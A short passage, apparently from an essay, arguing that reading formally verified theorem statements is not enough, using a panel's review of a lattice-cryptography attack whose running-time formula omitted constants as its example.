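The lattice results give another reason to doubt that reading statements is enough. The main difficulty was probably the running-time formula rather than the definitions. The formula looked alarming because it left out the constants, and the panel had to work through the attack itself to estimate its running time at n = 256. In principle, someone could have put an explicit running time into the theorem and had Lean check that too, but they would first have had to know that the constants mattered.

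The panel's members knew this because cryptographers spend much of their careers attacking each other's systems and have seen many attacks that looked impressive in theory but did nothing in practice. Someone who had only read the statements of such results could easily have told the public that the new encryption was broken.
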